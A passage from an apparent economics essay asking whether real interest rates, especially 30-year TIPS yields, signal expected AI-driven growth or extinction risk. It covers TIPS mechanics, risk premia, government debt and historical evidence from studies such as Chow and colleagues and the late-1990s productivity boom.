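If spending and variety both grow by 5% a year, the interest rate is ρ, as if there were no growth. But if spending grows by 30% and variety still grows by 5%, the rate with σ = 1 and ρ = 1% is 26%. To cancel the effect of 30% growth for thirty years, inventors would have to multiply the number of kinds of goods by about 2,600, and people would have to want each new kind as much as the old ones. This seems unlikely, though a single important invention could matter a great deal. For example, people might save for decades to afford a treatment that let them live much longer.

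New goods can also reduce measured growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives an example in which the supply of food grows by 5% a year until someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by only 1% a year. The invention makes people better off, but measured growth falls from 5% towards 1% because people spend a growing share of their money on quartets as they get more food than they need. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 1%, the real interest rate would fall from 11% towards 3%.

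Trammell concludes that either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other. Bond yields would be a poor guide to an explosion in prosperity alone, because they depend on how quickly people get more of the things they spend most of their money on.

### Keeping up with other people

People may keep saving during a boom if they are competing for scarce goods. If everyone in town wants one of the few houses by the sea, a doubling of all incomes may simply double the price of those houses. Someone hoping to buy one will be no closer to owning it, so they may save as hard as ever to keep up. This is one of the exceptions that Chow and colleagues accept.

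Whether growth still raises interest rates depends on how people compare themselves with others. If Anna cares about the ratio of her consumption to the average, an extra dollar does half as much for her when everyone else consumes twice as much. The interest rate is then ρ + g, whatever the value of σ. If she cares about the gap in dollars, an extra dollar is just as useful when everyone is rich, and the interest rate stays at ρ. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 1%, the rates are:

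| Growth | People care only about their own consumption | People care about the ratio | People care about the gap in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 10% | 21% | 11% | 1% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 1% |

If people care about the ratio of their consumption to their neighbours', growth and interest rates remain strongly linked. Caring about the ratio even strengthens the link if σ is above one. Caring about the gap in consumption instead removes the link completely, but that assumption becomes hard to believe when growth is explosive. It implies that someone who consumes $1,000 a year less than the neighbours minds it as much when the neighbours consume $5 million as when they consume $50,000.

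### Safer government debt

AI could also lower the yields on US government bonds without lowering other interest rates, by making it easier for the government to repay its debt. Yields would fall this way only if investors already see some risk in the bonds. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) argues that they do, because the premium they pay for the safety of Treasury bonds has shrunk and the bonds' prices fall on bad news about the budget.

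Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* how much the debt would gain from faster growth. Tax revenue rises with incomes, but the cost of programmes such as Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65. They cite the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on mandatory programmes. Faster growth would therefore raise revenue by more than it raised spending on these programmes.

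In this analysis, the value of the debt is the present value of future primary surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. On current forecasts, the government will mostly run deficits over the next thirty years, so the surpluses for that period have a present value of −$12.5 trillion. Investors still value the debt at about $32 trillion, so they must expect large surpluses, or some other correction, after 2055. If productivity grew 0.1 percentage points faster each year, the thirty-year figure would improve to −$11.2 trillion, a gain of $1.3 trillion. That estimate assumes real interest rates rise along with growth. If they didn't, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

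The $1.3 trillion is 4% of the value of the debt. Kung and colleagues estimate that nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. Part of that fall may already have happened. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 baseline assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, according to KfW (2026), a German state-owned development bank. Investors who share that forecast would push yields down further only if they came to expect AI to add more to growth.

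Real yields should fall by less than nominal yields. Kung and colleagues attribute 39% of a 101-basis-point fall in nominal yields to lower expected inflation, 44% to a lower term premium and 17% to a higher convenience yield, which is the return investors give up because Treasury bonds are easy to sell and to use as collateral. Lower expected inflation does not make TIPS more attractive, because they already compensate investors for inflation. If the same proportions apply to the 70-basis-point fall, the other two parts would account for about 43 basis points. That is probably too high for TIPS, since part of the term premium on ordinary bonds is compensation for inflation risk, and TIPS are harder to sell.

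Under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the real rate by only 10 basis points. A modest improvement in productivity could therefore affect the 30-year real yield more through the government's finances than through saving, and the yield could fall.

Yields cannot keep falling in proportion to the gain as growth gets faster. Kung and colleagues estimate that half a percentage point of extra growth would bring a gain of $6.5 trillion, five times as much. If yields fell in proportion, nominal yields would drop by 3.5 percentage points, which is probably more than investors now charge for all the risks of holding the debt. Once investors regard the debt as safe, better public finances cannot lower its yield much further, while faster growth keeps raising the interest rate. This is consistent with Wachter and Wachter's estimate that lower default risk would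 have a small effect in a much larger AI boom.

The government may also fail to keep the money. Kung and colleagues note that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003. *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, a Reuters analysis (Bahceli, 2026), adds that the government's labour costs would rise if productivity raised wages in the private sector. A working paper by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, described in Fortune (Bove, 2026), finds that AI could reduce US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the saving.

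According to Fortune (2026), the Yale Budget Lab similarly found that AI could completely reverse the rise in the national debt only if the government did not support the workers whom AI displaced. Such support would push interest rates up by using up the improvement in the public finances and by giving workers less reason to save as a precaution.

### Extinction risk under the same assumptions

Extinction risk still pushes the interest rate up under all of these mechanisms, and under most of them by as much as in the Ramsey rule. The effect is weaker if wealthy people enjoy owning wealth for its own sake. Extinction risk adds to ρ in Caballero's formula, but the formula divides ρ by 1 + θW, so if θW is 1, a 1% annual risk raises the interest rate by half a percentage point.

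The effect of extinction risk on interest rates may also be too small to notice if the same event could either kill people or make them poorer. In Chen's example, a leap in AI that has a 1% chance of happening each year lowers the safe rate by 2.1 points if everyone survives it. If one leap in ten killed everyone, the rate would still be 1.8 points lower than without AI. It would be higher than without AI only if more than about two-thirds of such leaps ended in extinction. The 30-year yield could therefore stay low even if investors were seriously worried about extinction, as long as they also thought that surviving would probably leave them poorer.

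## What the 30-year TIPS yield measures

The models predict the interest rate on a perfectly safe loan repaid in goods. Nobody trades such a loan, so people test the models against the yield on 30-year TIPS. These bonds are similar to that loan, but their yield also includes compensation for risk, and some of their terms that hardly matter today could matter a lot in an economy transformed by AI.

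### How the bond works

In February 2026 the Treasury sold a 30-year TIPS that pays annual interest, called the coupon, of 2.375% of its inflation-adjusted principal. Enna (2026), in *Will this week’s stellar 30-year TIPS auction attract investors?*, calculated what the bond would cost a buyer six months later. By then the price index had risen by about 3.1%, so $10,000 of original principal had become $10,305.50. The market price was $87.41 for every $100 of adjusted principal, so the buyer would pay $9,008, plus about $11 for interest already earned.

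The first half-yearly interest payment would be about $122, and later ones would rise with prices. If the index doubles between the bond's issue and February 2056, the Treasury will repay $20,000. A buyer at that price who holds the bond to maturity earns about 3.02% a year above inflation, whatever inflation turns out to be. The price was so far below the principal because the bond's yield had risen from 2.47% when the Treasury first sold it.

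The statistics agency publishes each month's consumer price index (CPI) in the middle of the following month, so the Treasury has to adjust the principal with old data. Under the formula in *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright, 2008), the reference index on the first day of August is May's CPI. It then moves a little each day towards June's, which it reaches on the first of September. The average lag is about two and a half months.

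When inflation is steady, the lag makes no difference, because it applies both when the investor buys and when the Treasury repays. If inflation rises from 2% at purchase to 20% at maturity, the final payment falls about 3% short, but over thirty years that lowers the return by only roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year.

If the bond matures after a period of deflation, the US Treasury pays back the original principal instead of the smaller adjusted amount. This floor applies only to the principal, so the interest payments can still shrink.

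A government shutdown in autumn 2025 left a gap in the index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not survey prices in October, so it carried forward September's prices for most goods and services and April's figures for rents. Under its rules, the Treasury fills such a gap by extending the last available 12-month change in the index. In *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*, the department set the October figure at 325.604 and said it would keep that number even if the Bureau later published a real one. TIPS yields had risen slightly in the days before Kitco published *US government shutdown may prompt first-ever workaround for inflation-protected bonds* (2025), in which a Citi strategist said missing data made investors demand a higher premium. One estimated month has little effect on a bond that matures in 2056, but the episode shows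 that doubts about the index can move the yield without any change in expected growth.

### Where the daily figure comes from

The US Treasury has sold TIPS since 1997. It issued the first three 30-year TIPS in April 1998, April 1999 and October 2001, according to its *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for September 2025* (2025), and then issued no more at that maturity until February 2010.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects price quotations for the most recently auctioned TIPS at about 3:30 pm each business day. According to its *Interest Rate Statistics*, the US Treasury uses the bid prices, which are what dealers offer to pay, to draw a curve relating yield to maturity. It then reads the curve at 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years. This gives a 30-year yield every business day, even in August, when the newest 30-year bond has 29 and a half years left.

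The St. Louis Fed's daily series of 30-year TIPS yields starts on 22 February 2010, so a record in it is only a record since that date. The series leaves out earlier yields, such as the 3.465% at which investors bought 30-year TIPS in October 2001.

The published figure is a par yield, the coupon rate a new bond would need to sell for exactly its principal. The formulas for growth and extinction risk instead give the yield on a loan repaid in one sum, which bond traders call a zero-coupon yield. Federal Reserve staff estimate zero-coupon real yields by fitting a smooth curve with six parameters to the prices of nearly all outstanding TIPS. Their estimates go back to 1999 but stop at a maturity of 20 years, so they don't directly cover the decade after that, when many people expect AI to have its largest effects.

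The two kinds of yield are usually close. If lenders earn 2.8% a year for twenty years and 3.6% for the next ten, the 30-year par yield is about 3.0% and the zero-coupon yield about 3.1%. The gap is much larger when lenders expect rates to jump. In the earlier example of explosive growth that begins after twenty years, the zero-coupon yield was almost 12% but the par yield was only 5.8%.

### What the yield contains

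Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, divide the yield into three parts:

TIPS yield = expected real short-term rate + real term premium + liquidity premium

The first part, averaged over the bond's life, is the one that expected growth should raise. The liquidity premium pays investors for holding a bond that is harder to sell than an ordinary Treasury bond.

Investors' expectations about the distant future are the hardest part to measure. Christensen and Rudebusch use four models to estimate the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years from now. All four estimates have risen about one percentage point since 2020 or 2021, but on any given day the highest is about a point above the lowest.

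Suppose the yield is 3% and the liquidity premium is 0.3 points. If investors expect short-term rates to average 1.5%, the term premium is 1.2 points. If they expect 2.5%, it is 0.2 points. So if two models' estimates of expected short-term rates differ by one point, one can imply a large term premium and the other a negligible one.

In *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, Covitz and Engstrom (2026) attribute much more of the recent rise to risk. They take the one-year interest rate that bond prices imply for nine years ahead and subtract expected inflation, a premium for inflation risk and an estimate of the expected real rate. The remainder, which they call the real risk premium, has risen by about two percentage points in a few years. They think expected real rates have probably risen too, but by much less.

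Their results can be read another way. They measure the inflation terms by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS, so the remainder is the TIPS rate for that year minus the expected real rate. That remainder includes any liquidity premium and any error in the estimate of what investors expect. The estimate comes from a survey of forecasters, a statistical trend and a model of the neutral rate based on past economic data. If bond investors expected an AI boom in the 2030s and the forecasters did not, the method would count the investors' belief as a risk premium.

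Models fitted to bond prices have a related weakness. They use a few decades of data to estimate how long changes in interest rates last, and Kim and colleagues warn that such short samples can make changes look too temporary. One model they examined implied that expected inflation returns to its average in less than five years, so the model's long-run inflation forecast barely moved. A model that similarly underestimates how long changes in real rates last would treat a lasting rise in the real rates investors expect as a higher term premium.

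Economists have better evidence on liquidity. Long-term investors gradually buy up each TIPS and hold it, which makes older bonds harder to trade. *The TIPS Liquidity Premium* (Andreasen, Christensen and Riddell, 2020) compares the prices of similar payments from bonds of different ages to estimate the resulting premium. Its estimates average 0.34 percentage points for maturities of up to ten years, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points, in data that end in 2013. According to Kim and colleagues, the premium was high when the TIPS market was new and again in the financial crisis of 2008–09, when investors rushed into ordinary Treasury bonds.

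The premium on the newest 30-year bond may be smaller. Andreasen and colleagues also measured the gap, in yield, between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. Each year of age widened this gap by 3.1 basis points for five-year TIPS and 1.0 for ten-year TIPS, but only 0.2 for 30-year TIPS. The gap was about 4 basis points for older five- and ten-year TIPS, ten times as wide as for ordinary ten-year Treasuries.

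None of these estimates covers more than the next ten years, but two-thirds of a 30-year bond's life comes after that. To estimate what investors expect for the 2040s, researchers have to assume that the premiums for those years resemble those for the early 2030s, or find a way to study the later years separately.

### The rate for a distant decade

Comparing two maturities gives the rate for the years between them. Suppose a 20-year loan repaid in one sum yields 2.8% a year and a 30-year loan yields 3.0%. An investor who makes the 30-year loan earns 30 × 3.0 = 90 points of interest in total, ignoring compounding. Someone who makes the 20-year loan has earned 20 × 2.8 = 56 points when it ends, and has to earn the other 34 in the last ten years to do equally well. The implied rate for years 21 to 30 is

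(30 × 3.0% − 20 × 2.8%) / 10 = 3.4%

Economists call this a forward rate. It is useful for studying AI's economic effects because an expected boom in the 2050s should raise it without affecting rates for the 2030s, and higher Federal Reserve rates over the next two years should leave it unchanged.

The quoted TIPS yields are par yields. When the curve slopes upwards, applying the formula to par yields understates the rate for the last decade, because a 30-year bond pays much of its interest before then. If 2.8% and 3.0% are par yields, the rate for the last decade is about 3.6%. The error is much larger in the example of explosive growth after twenty years, where the formula would turn par yields of 3.0% and 5.8% into a rate of 11% for the last decade, when the true rate is 31%.

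Small errors in the yields also produce larger errors in the forward rate. If the 30-year yield is 3 basis points too high and the 20-year yield is 3 basis points too low, the forward rate is 15 basis points too high. The Treasury no longer sells 20-year TIPS, so no newly issued bond gives a precise 20-year yield. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that the curve fitted well overall, but that bonds with 20 to 30 years left had some of the largest errors, typically a few basis points.

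Even without a term premium, a forward rate also differs from the rate people expect. If real rates are equally likely to average 2% or 4% over the next thirty years, a promise of $100 at the end is worth $55 today in the first case and $31 in the second. An investor who doesn't mind risk would pay the average, $43, which is a yield of 2.85% rather than 3%, because low rates raise the price more than high rates reduce it. This effect, called convexity, grows with maturity and uncertainty, so it lowers forward rates most for the decades people know least about. Gürkaynak and colleagues think it is the most likely reason real forward rates sloped down at long maturities in June 2005.

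### When the price index misses what people gain

TIPS protect their owners against changes in the CPI, but the CPI may measure the cost of living poorly during an AI boom. Statisticians usually add a new product only after it has become common, and they struggle to judge how much a product has improved since last year. If they miss some of the improvement, measured inflation is too high. TIPS owners then gain, because the Treasury pays them for price increases that did not make them worse off.

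Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 7% a year, but official statistics record only 5% because they miss some of the improvement in quality. They therefore overstate inflation by 2 points. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, lenders want a true real return of 8%, but they accept a quoted yield of 6% because the bond's inflation adjustment gives them the other 2 points. Under the Ramsey rule, a 6% yield implies that investors expect growth of 5%, which matches the official figure but understates the rise in living standards. With σ = 0.5, the true real return is 15%, the quoted yield is 13% and the inferred growth rate is 6%.

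This calculation treats a better product as more of the old one. If new products also keep extra money valuable as people get richer, as in Trammell's examples, the yield would be lower still. The TIPS yield is therefore better at detecting a boom in the output of existing goods than one mainly in new medicines or entertainment.

### When prices fall

AI could cause deflation by making many things cheaper to produce, although a central bank can keep inflation near its target by setting lower interest rates. If prices did fall for a long time, TIPS' guarantee to repay at least the original principal would become valuable.

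If prices fall by 1% a year for thirty years, they end up 26% lower. The owner of a new bond gets back the full $100 instead of the adjusted principal of $74, so the repayment buys 35% more. A new bond quoted at 3.0% would earn a real return of nearly 3.7% a year. Investors who were certain of this deflation and wanted a real return of 3% would accept a quoted yield of 2.3%. Someone who ignored the floor would think the real interest rate had fallen by 0.7 percentage points.

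The floor matters much less for old bonds, whose principal has grown with inflation. The bond issued in October 2001 started from a price index of 177.5, and the Treasury used 325.604 for October 2025, so prices would have to fall by about 45% before the floor benefited the bond's owner. But the daily series follows the newest bonds, which have the most valuable floors.

Investors show little sign of expecting deflation. Breakeven inflation, the gap between the yields on ordinary 30-year Treasuries and TIPS, was 2.24% in August 2026 by Enna's figures, and actual inflation had averaged 2.5% over the previous thirty years. That gap is consistent with a small chance of severe deflation, but the deflation floor is probably lowering the TIPS yield only a little now. British index-linked bonds offer a rough check because they have no such floor, so deflation fears should not lower their yields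 in the same way.

### When the government does not pay as promised

The formulas assume that lenders get their money back if they are alive to receive it. A government under strain could miss payments, tax the interest heavily or change the inflation adjustment. Investors who see a 1% chance each year of losing everything want about one extra percentage point of yield, or about half a point if they expect to recover half their money.

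A risk of total default raises the yield just as a risk of extinction does, so it is hard to infer beliefs about AI from the yield alone. Someone who expects a violent transition in the 2040s, in which most people survive but old financial claims become worthless, will refuse to lend at today's rates. Faster growth would make ordinary default less likely, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue, but it would not prevent a government that can pay from choosing not to.

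Changing the index would be a less visible way for the government to pay investors less. The US Treasury's regulations note that the Treasury has no control over the CPI, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of the Department of Labor. They also cover cases where the Bureau discontinues the index, or where a law or executive order alters it in a way that materially harms investors. The Treasury Secretary, an interested party, decides whether the harm is material. If investors expected a new method to lower measured inflation by half a percentage point a year while true inflation stayed the same, they would demand a quoted yield about half a point higher.

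These problems push the yield in different directions. Deflation and overlooked improvements make the quoted yield lower than the true return, while fear of default or of a less generous index makes it higher than the return investors expect. If the economy grew 30% a year, these distortions would probably be small compared with the effect of growth on the yield, but in a milder boom each could be as large as that effect.

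### Index-linked bonds in other countries

Other governments also sell inflation-linked bonds. Chow and colleagues use yields from Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the United States since 1999. A worldwide AI boom should raise real yields in all four countries, but worries about the US budget should affect American bonds most. So if only TIPS yields rise, AI is probably not the cause.

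Comparing the levels of these yields is less informative. British bonds follow the retail price index, which has usually risen faster than consumer prices, so their owners accept a lower quoted yield. British pension funds also buy long index-linked bonds to match the pensions they owe, almost regardless of price. This may help to explain how the government could sell a 50-year bond at −2.4% in 2021, a yield that reflected pension regulation more than expected growth. Canada stopped issuing inflation-linked bonds in 2022. Changes in yields over a few months are easier to compare because these differences tend to change slowly.

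For countries without index-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues subtract forecasters' inflation expectations from the yields on ordinary bonds. This avoids the deflation floor and liquidity premium on TIPS, but it adds an inflation risk premium and assumes that investors expect the same inflation as the forecasters.

### Shares, AI companies and land

Government bond yields may be a clearer sign of an expected AI boom than the share prices of AI companies. Faster growth raises dividends but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and these have opposite effects on share prices.

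A simple formula shows which effect wins. If dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption forever, and investors want 5 points more from shares than from safe loans, then a share that will pay $1 next year is worth

1 / (r + 5% − g)

Here is what happens when expected growth rises permanently from 2% to 5%, with r from the Ramsey rule and ρ = 1%:

| σ | Real interest rate | Share price per $1 of dividends | Change in share price |
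|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises from 5% to 11% | $12.50 to $9.10 | −27% |
| 1 | rises from 3% to 6% | $16.70 to $16.70 | none |
| 2 | rises from 2% to 3.5% | $20.00 to $28.60 | +43% |

The same news can raise share prices by almost half or lower them by a quarter, depending on a parameter that economists can't measure well. The interest rate rises in every row. With σ = 1 and growth of 2%, an extra 1% annual risk of extinction would reduce the share price from $16.70 to $14.30.

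Shares in AI companies should benefit more from AI than the average share, but their prices depend on who will earn the profits. Competition might pass nearly all the gains to customers, or governments might tax them away. The most successful company may not exist yet. A company's share price can also be high because its product takes business from other software firms, even if the product doesn't make the economy grow much faster. AI share prices are therefore a poor guide to how rich the public expects to be, although they are a reasonable guide to the profits investors expect from AI.

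AI's effect on land prices is also uncertain. Nobody can make more land, so if machines can produce everything else cheaply, good locations might take a growing share of people's spending, and land prices would rise despite higher interest rates. But AI could also make locations less scarce, for example by reducing the need to live near an office or, as Cowen imagines, by making deserts habitable. If rents only kept pace with the economy, land prices would follow the same formula as share prices and depend on σ in the same way. Extinction would make land worthless too.

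Bonds avoid part of this problem because AI cannot increase what they pay. A TIPS pays enough to buy a fixed quantity of the goods in the CPI. Apart from the deflation floor and the risk of default, news about AI therefore affects its price only by changing how much investors value having those goods in the future. This is an advantage over shares and land, although the yield can still fall if bond buyers expect AI to make them poorer.

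## Whether growth and real interest rates have moved together in the past

If expected growth raises the real interest rate, real rates should have been higher in fast-growing countries and decades. Economists have looked for this pattern in data that go back centuries. Some found it, and others found no link or a negative one. They disagree partly because nobody in 1920 recorded how much growth or inflation lenders expected, so researchers have to estimate both.

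### Estimates based on past inflation

The chart that Menzie Chinn cited in reply to Stephen Miran comes from *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, by Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015). They collected short-term interest rates and prices for 17 countries, starting as early as 1800. To estimate expected inflation, they measured how well each year's inflation had predicted the next year's over the previous 30 years. Suppose inflation averaged 2%, and half of any departure from that average usually lasted into the next year. After a year of 6% inflation, the method forecasts 4%, so a central bank rate of 5% counts as a real rate of 1%.

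They then averaged US growth and real rates over whole business cycles, to remove the temporary effects of monetary policy. Over the seven cycles that ended between 1969 and 2007, the correlation was −0.40, so faster growth tended to go with lower real rates. But leaving out one cycle changes the correlation to +0.32. That cycle lasted barely more than a year and ended in 1981, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation with very high rates. In annual data covering 29 cycles since 1869, the correlation is +0.23, but it becomes −0.23 without the cycles that ended in 1920 and 1948, shortly after the world wars.

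Comparing countries gives equally fragile results. Rich countries that grew faster had higher average real rates in each of four periods, the longest starting in 1971. But for 1984 to 2014, the correlation turns negative without Australia. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that growth has at most a modest link with real rates and that other influences dominate.

In *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, Lunsford and West (2018) compared the US real rate with more than 30 variables, mostly from 1890 to 2016. They forecast inflation from past inflation and used ten-year averages and a statistical filter to isolate slow movements. Faster growth in GDP and consumption per person accompanied higher real rates after 1950, but not over the whole period. All six of their estimates of the relationship between total factor productivity growth and the real rate were negative. From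 the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, for example, productivity growth rose while the real rate fell.

Two variables did behave as theory predicts. Real rates were higher when total hours of work grew quickly, and lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, the years in which people save most. The link with hours weakens the case that AI would raise real rates, because AI is supposed to speed up growth by raising productivity rather than hours of work. AI systems might act like extra workers and make capital scarce, as a growing workforce does, but that cannot be tested with the historical data.

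These results are less precise than they might appear, because 127 years of data contain only about 12 separate decades. Lunsford and West therefore call a correlation significant if a 68% confidence interval excludes zero, a test that a variable unrelated to interest rates would pass about one time in three. The world wars also strongly influence the results. The estimated real rate for 1917 is −17.7%, because inflation was around 20% and interest rates barely responded. During the wars the government kept rates low and sold much of its debt to buyers who had little choice, so wartime rates do not show what savers would have accepted freely. In related work on 1914 to 2016, Lunsford found that the negative correlation with productivity nearly disappears without the Depression and the two wars, according to Central Banking's *Low productivity might not be weighing on real rates*.

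### Seven centuries of long-term rates

Short-term rates are poorly suited to testing a theory about long-term rates. In *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) use long-maturity debt instead. They find that real rates have fallen since the Renaissance, by about 1.6 basis points a year according to a summary from the NBER, a US economic research organisation. That adds up to about 11 percentage points over seven centuries.

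Productivity growth was negligible for most of the centuries over which real interest rates fell, then rose to about 2% a year after the Industrial Revolution without any matching rise in real rates. Rogoff and colleagues conclude that neither productivity nor demographic change looks like a promising cause of the long decline in rates.

But lending to a medieval king was much riskier than lending to a modern government, and a gradual fall in default risk would have lowered yields whatever happened to growth. Chow and colleagues make this objection to Schmelzing's earlier work, in which real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared they would not be repaid. People may also have become more patient over the centuries. Either trend could have hidden an effect of growth of two or three percentage points. So the long record is good evidence that growth has not been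 the main influence on real rates, but weaker evidence that it has no influence.

### Bond yields and forecasters' expectations

Chow and colleagues think the older studies failed to find a link because they measured expected inflation badly. In September 2023, US prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, but inflation was falling fast and professional forecasters expected only 2.7% for the year ahead. Someone who projected the past year's inflation forward would have underestimated the real rate by a percentage point. The methods of Hamilton, Lunsford and their co-authors usually allow inflation to drift back towards its average, so their errors would often be smaller. But a formula based on past inflation cannot take account of news. Chow and colleagues make the same criticism of a 2022 paper by Borio and co-authors.

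The older studies also mostly compare real rates with the growth that actually happened, whereas the theory concerns expected growth.

In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues use data that come closer to what people expected. They take ten-year yields from inflation-linked bonds in 14 countries. For a larger group of up to 89 countries, they use ordinary bond yields minus forecasters' expected inflation, and the same surveys supply expected growth. They then estimate how much higher the real rate is when forecasters expect an extra percentage point of growth a year:

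| Comparison | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and the twelve based on changes average 0.53. Under the Ramsey rule this number is 1/σ, so the average implies a σ of about 1.9, close to the top of the range economists usually assume. The true effect could be larger, because the estimates will be too low if the forecasters' views differ from those of bond investors, or if errors in the real rates happen to offset the effect of growth.

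Changes in expected growth explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so an investor could have predicted very little about changes in yields from a rise in growth forecasts. In an older example from the United States, private forecasters lowered their expectations of long-run growth without changing their long-run forecasts of the real short-term rate, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*

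The adjustment for default risk is another source of error. Chow and colleagues infer the chance of default from the price of insurance against it, assuming lenders would recover 60% of their money. If the insurance costs one percentage point a year, the implied chance of default is about 2.5% a year. They subtract all 2.5 points from the yield, although the expected loss is only one point, so they probably subtract too much for risky countries. The effect of growth remains positive and significant when they subtract the price of the insurance instead.

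### Overlapping data and shared trends

Chow and colleagues also compare real yields with growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Growth was faster after higher yields. The line they fit to the ten-year data implies growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade for the United States, where the yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for Britain, where it was −0.2%.

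These charts contain much less information than you would expect from the number of points. US yields are available only from 1999, so by 2022 just four year-end yields had a full 20 years of growth after them. The first of these 20-year periods ran from 2000 to 2019 and the last from 2003 to 2022, so they share 17 years. The four countries also went through many of the same booms and recessions. Chow and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the charts as merely suggestive.

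Ageing might explain the pattern too. It slows growth by shrinking the workforce, and it can lower interest rates because people save for longer retirements. Growth and real rates would then fall together even if expected growth had no effect on saving. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, account for about 4 percentage points of a 4.5-point fall in real rates. They find that slower expected growth contributed, but less than shifts in saving and investment, including those caused by ageing.

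The estimates based on changes deal with this objection better than the charts do. A population hardly ages between one survey and the next, so ageing cannot explain why real rates rise in the months when forecasters become more optimistic. Ageing could matter more over five years, and the estimates do not control for it separately. Other news could also move growth forecasts and real rates quickly. At the start of a financial crisis, for example, forecasters expect less growth, while frightened investors buy safe bonds and lower yields for a reason other than the change in expected growth.

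Chow and colleagues planned to use announcements of new patents to show that growth expectations cause the change in rates, since these announcements might change expected growth without affecting saving in other ways. That part of their 2023 draft was unfinished. They write in the abstract of the December 2024 version, reposted in climateerinvest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), that higher growth expectations "cause" higher long-term real rates.

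### From small revisions to explosive growth

All this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates. Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because their measures of real rates are unreliable in volatile times. Including these cases does not change the signs. A rise in growth from 2% to 30% would be 56 times the largest revision they kept.

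If the estimates in the table held for such a large change, 28 extra points of growth would raise the ten-year real rate by 5 to 28 points. Even a 5-point rise would exceed the whole decline that Rachel and Smith set out to explain, so other influences would be unlikely to hide it. One extra point of growth would raise the rate by only 0.2 to 1 point, which other influences could easily hide. Historical data cannot show whether the effect would stay proportional, because they include no economy that grew nearly that fast.

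### The productivity boom of the late 1990s

The closest recent precedent for a technology boom began in the United States around 1996. Output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7% before, according to *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026). By the end of that period, workers were producing 14% more per hour than the earlier trend implied.

TIPS already existed for most of the boom. The Treasury sets each bond's coupon slightly below the yield at auction, so the coupons are a rough record of real yields:

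| Date of issue | 10-year TIPS coupon | 30-year TIPS coupon |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 3.375% | – |
| April 1998 | – | 3.625% |
| April 1999 | – | 3.875% |
| January 2000 | 4.25% | – |
| October 2001 | – | 3.375% |
| January 2004 | 2% | – |

The first three years fit the theory well. The ten-year real yield rose by almost 0.9 points while productivity grew 1.9 points faster than before. That ratio is close to the estimate by Chow and colleagues of half a point per point of growth. Yields rose even though the government was moving into surplus, which should have lowered them. But the Federal Reserve was also raising short-term rates from mid-1999.

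Productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004, but by then the ten-year real yield had fallen by more than two percentage points. Share prices had crashed, the economy had gone through a recession and the Federal Reserve had cut rates sharply. *Understanding inflation indexed bond markets* (Campbell, 2009) describes a "massive decline" in long-term real rates from the 1990s until 2008. If the productivity boom did raise real yields, other forces reversed the effect before the boom ended.

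Klein argues that real rates today are too low for a repeat of the late-1990s boom, since they rose last time from a higher starting point. But TIPS were new and hard to sell then, which raised their yields, and the population has aged since, which weakens the comparison. Even with these differences, the 30-year TIPS sold in 1999 yielded less than one percentage point more than the 3.02% available in August 2026.

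A productivity boom lasting five to ten years might not move the 30-year yield much. An investor told Klein that the share prices of AI companies imply about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over that period. If each point of growth adds half a point to real interest rates, ten years of that growth would raise the ten-year real rate by about 0.75 points, but the real rate on a 30-year loan repaid in one sum by only 0.25 points.

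### Whether people who expect to die sooner save less

The effect of extinction risk on interest rates is harder to test, because humanity has never faced a widely recognised risk of extinction that came and went. But researchers can observe how individuals respond when they learn they will live longer or die sooner.

Chow and colleagues review several such studies. In Malawi, Baranov and Kohler compared places and times with and without access to a new AIDS treatment. Where the treatment raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Ciancio and co-authors ran an experiment, also in Malawi, with people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live. Those who received accurate information invested more in farming and livestock.

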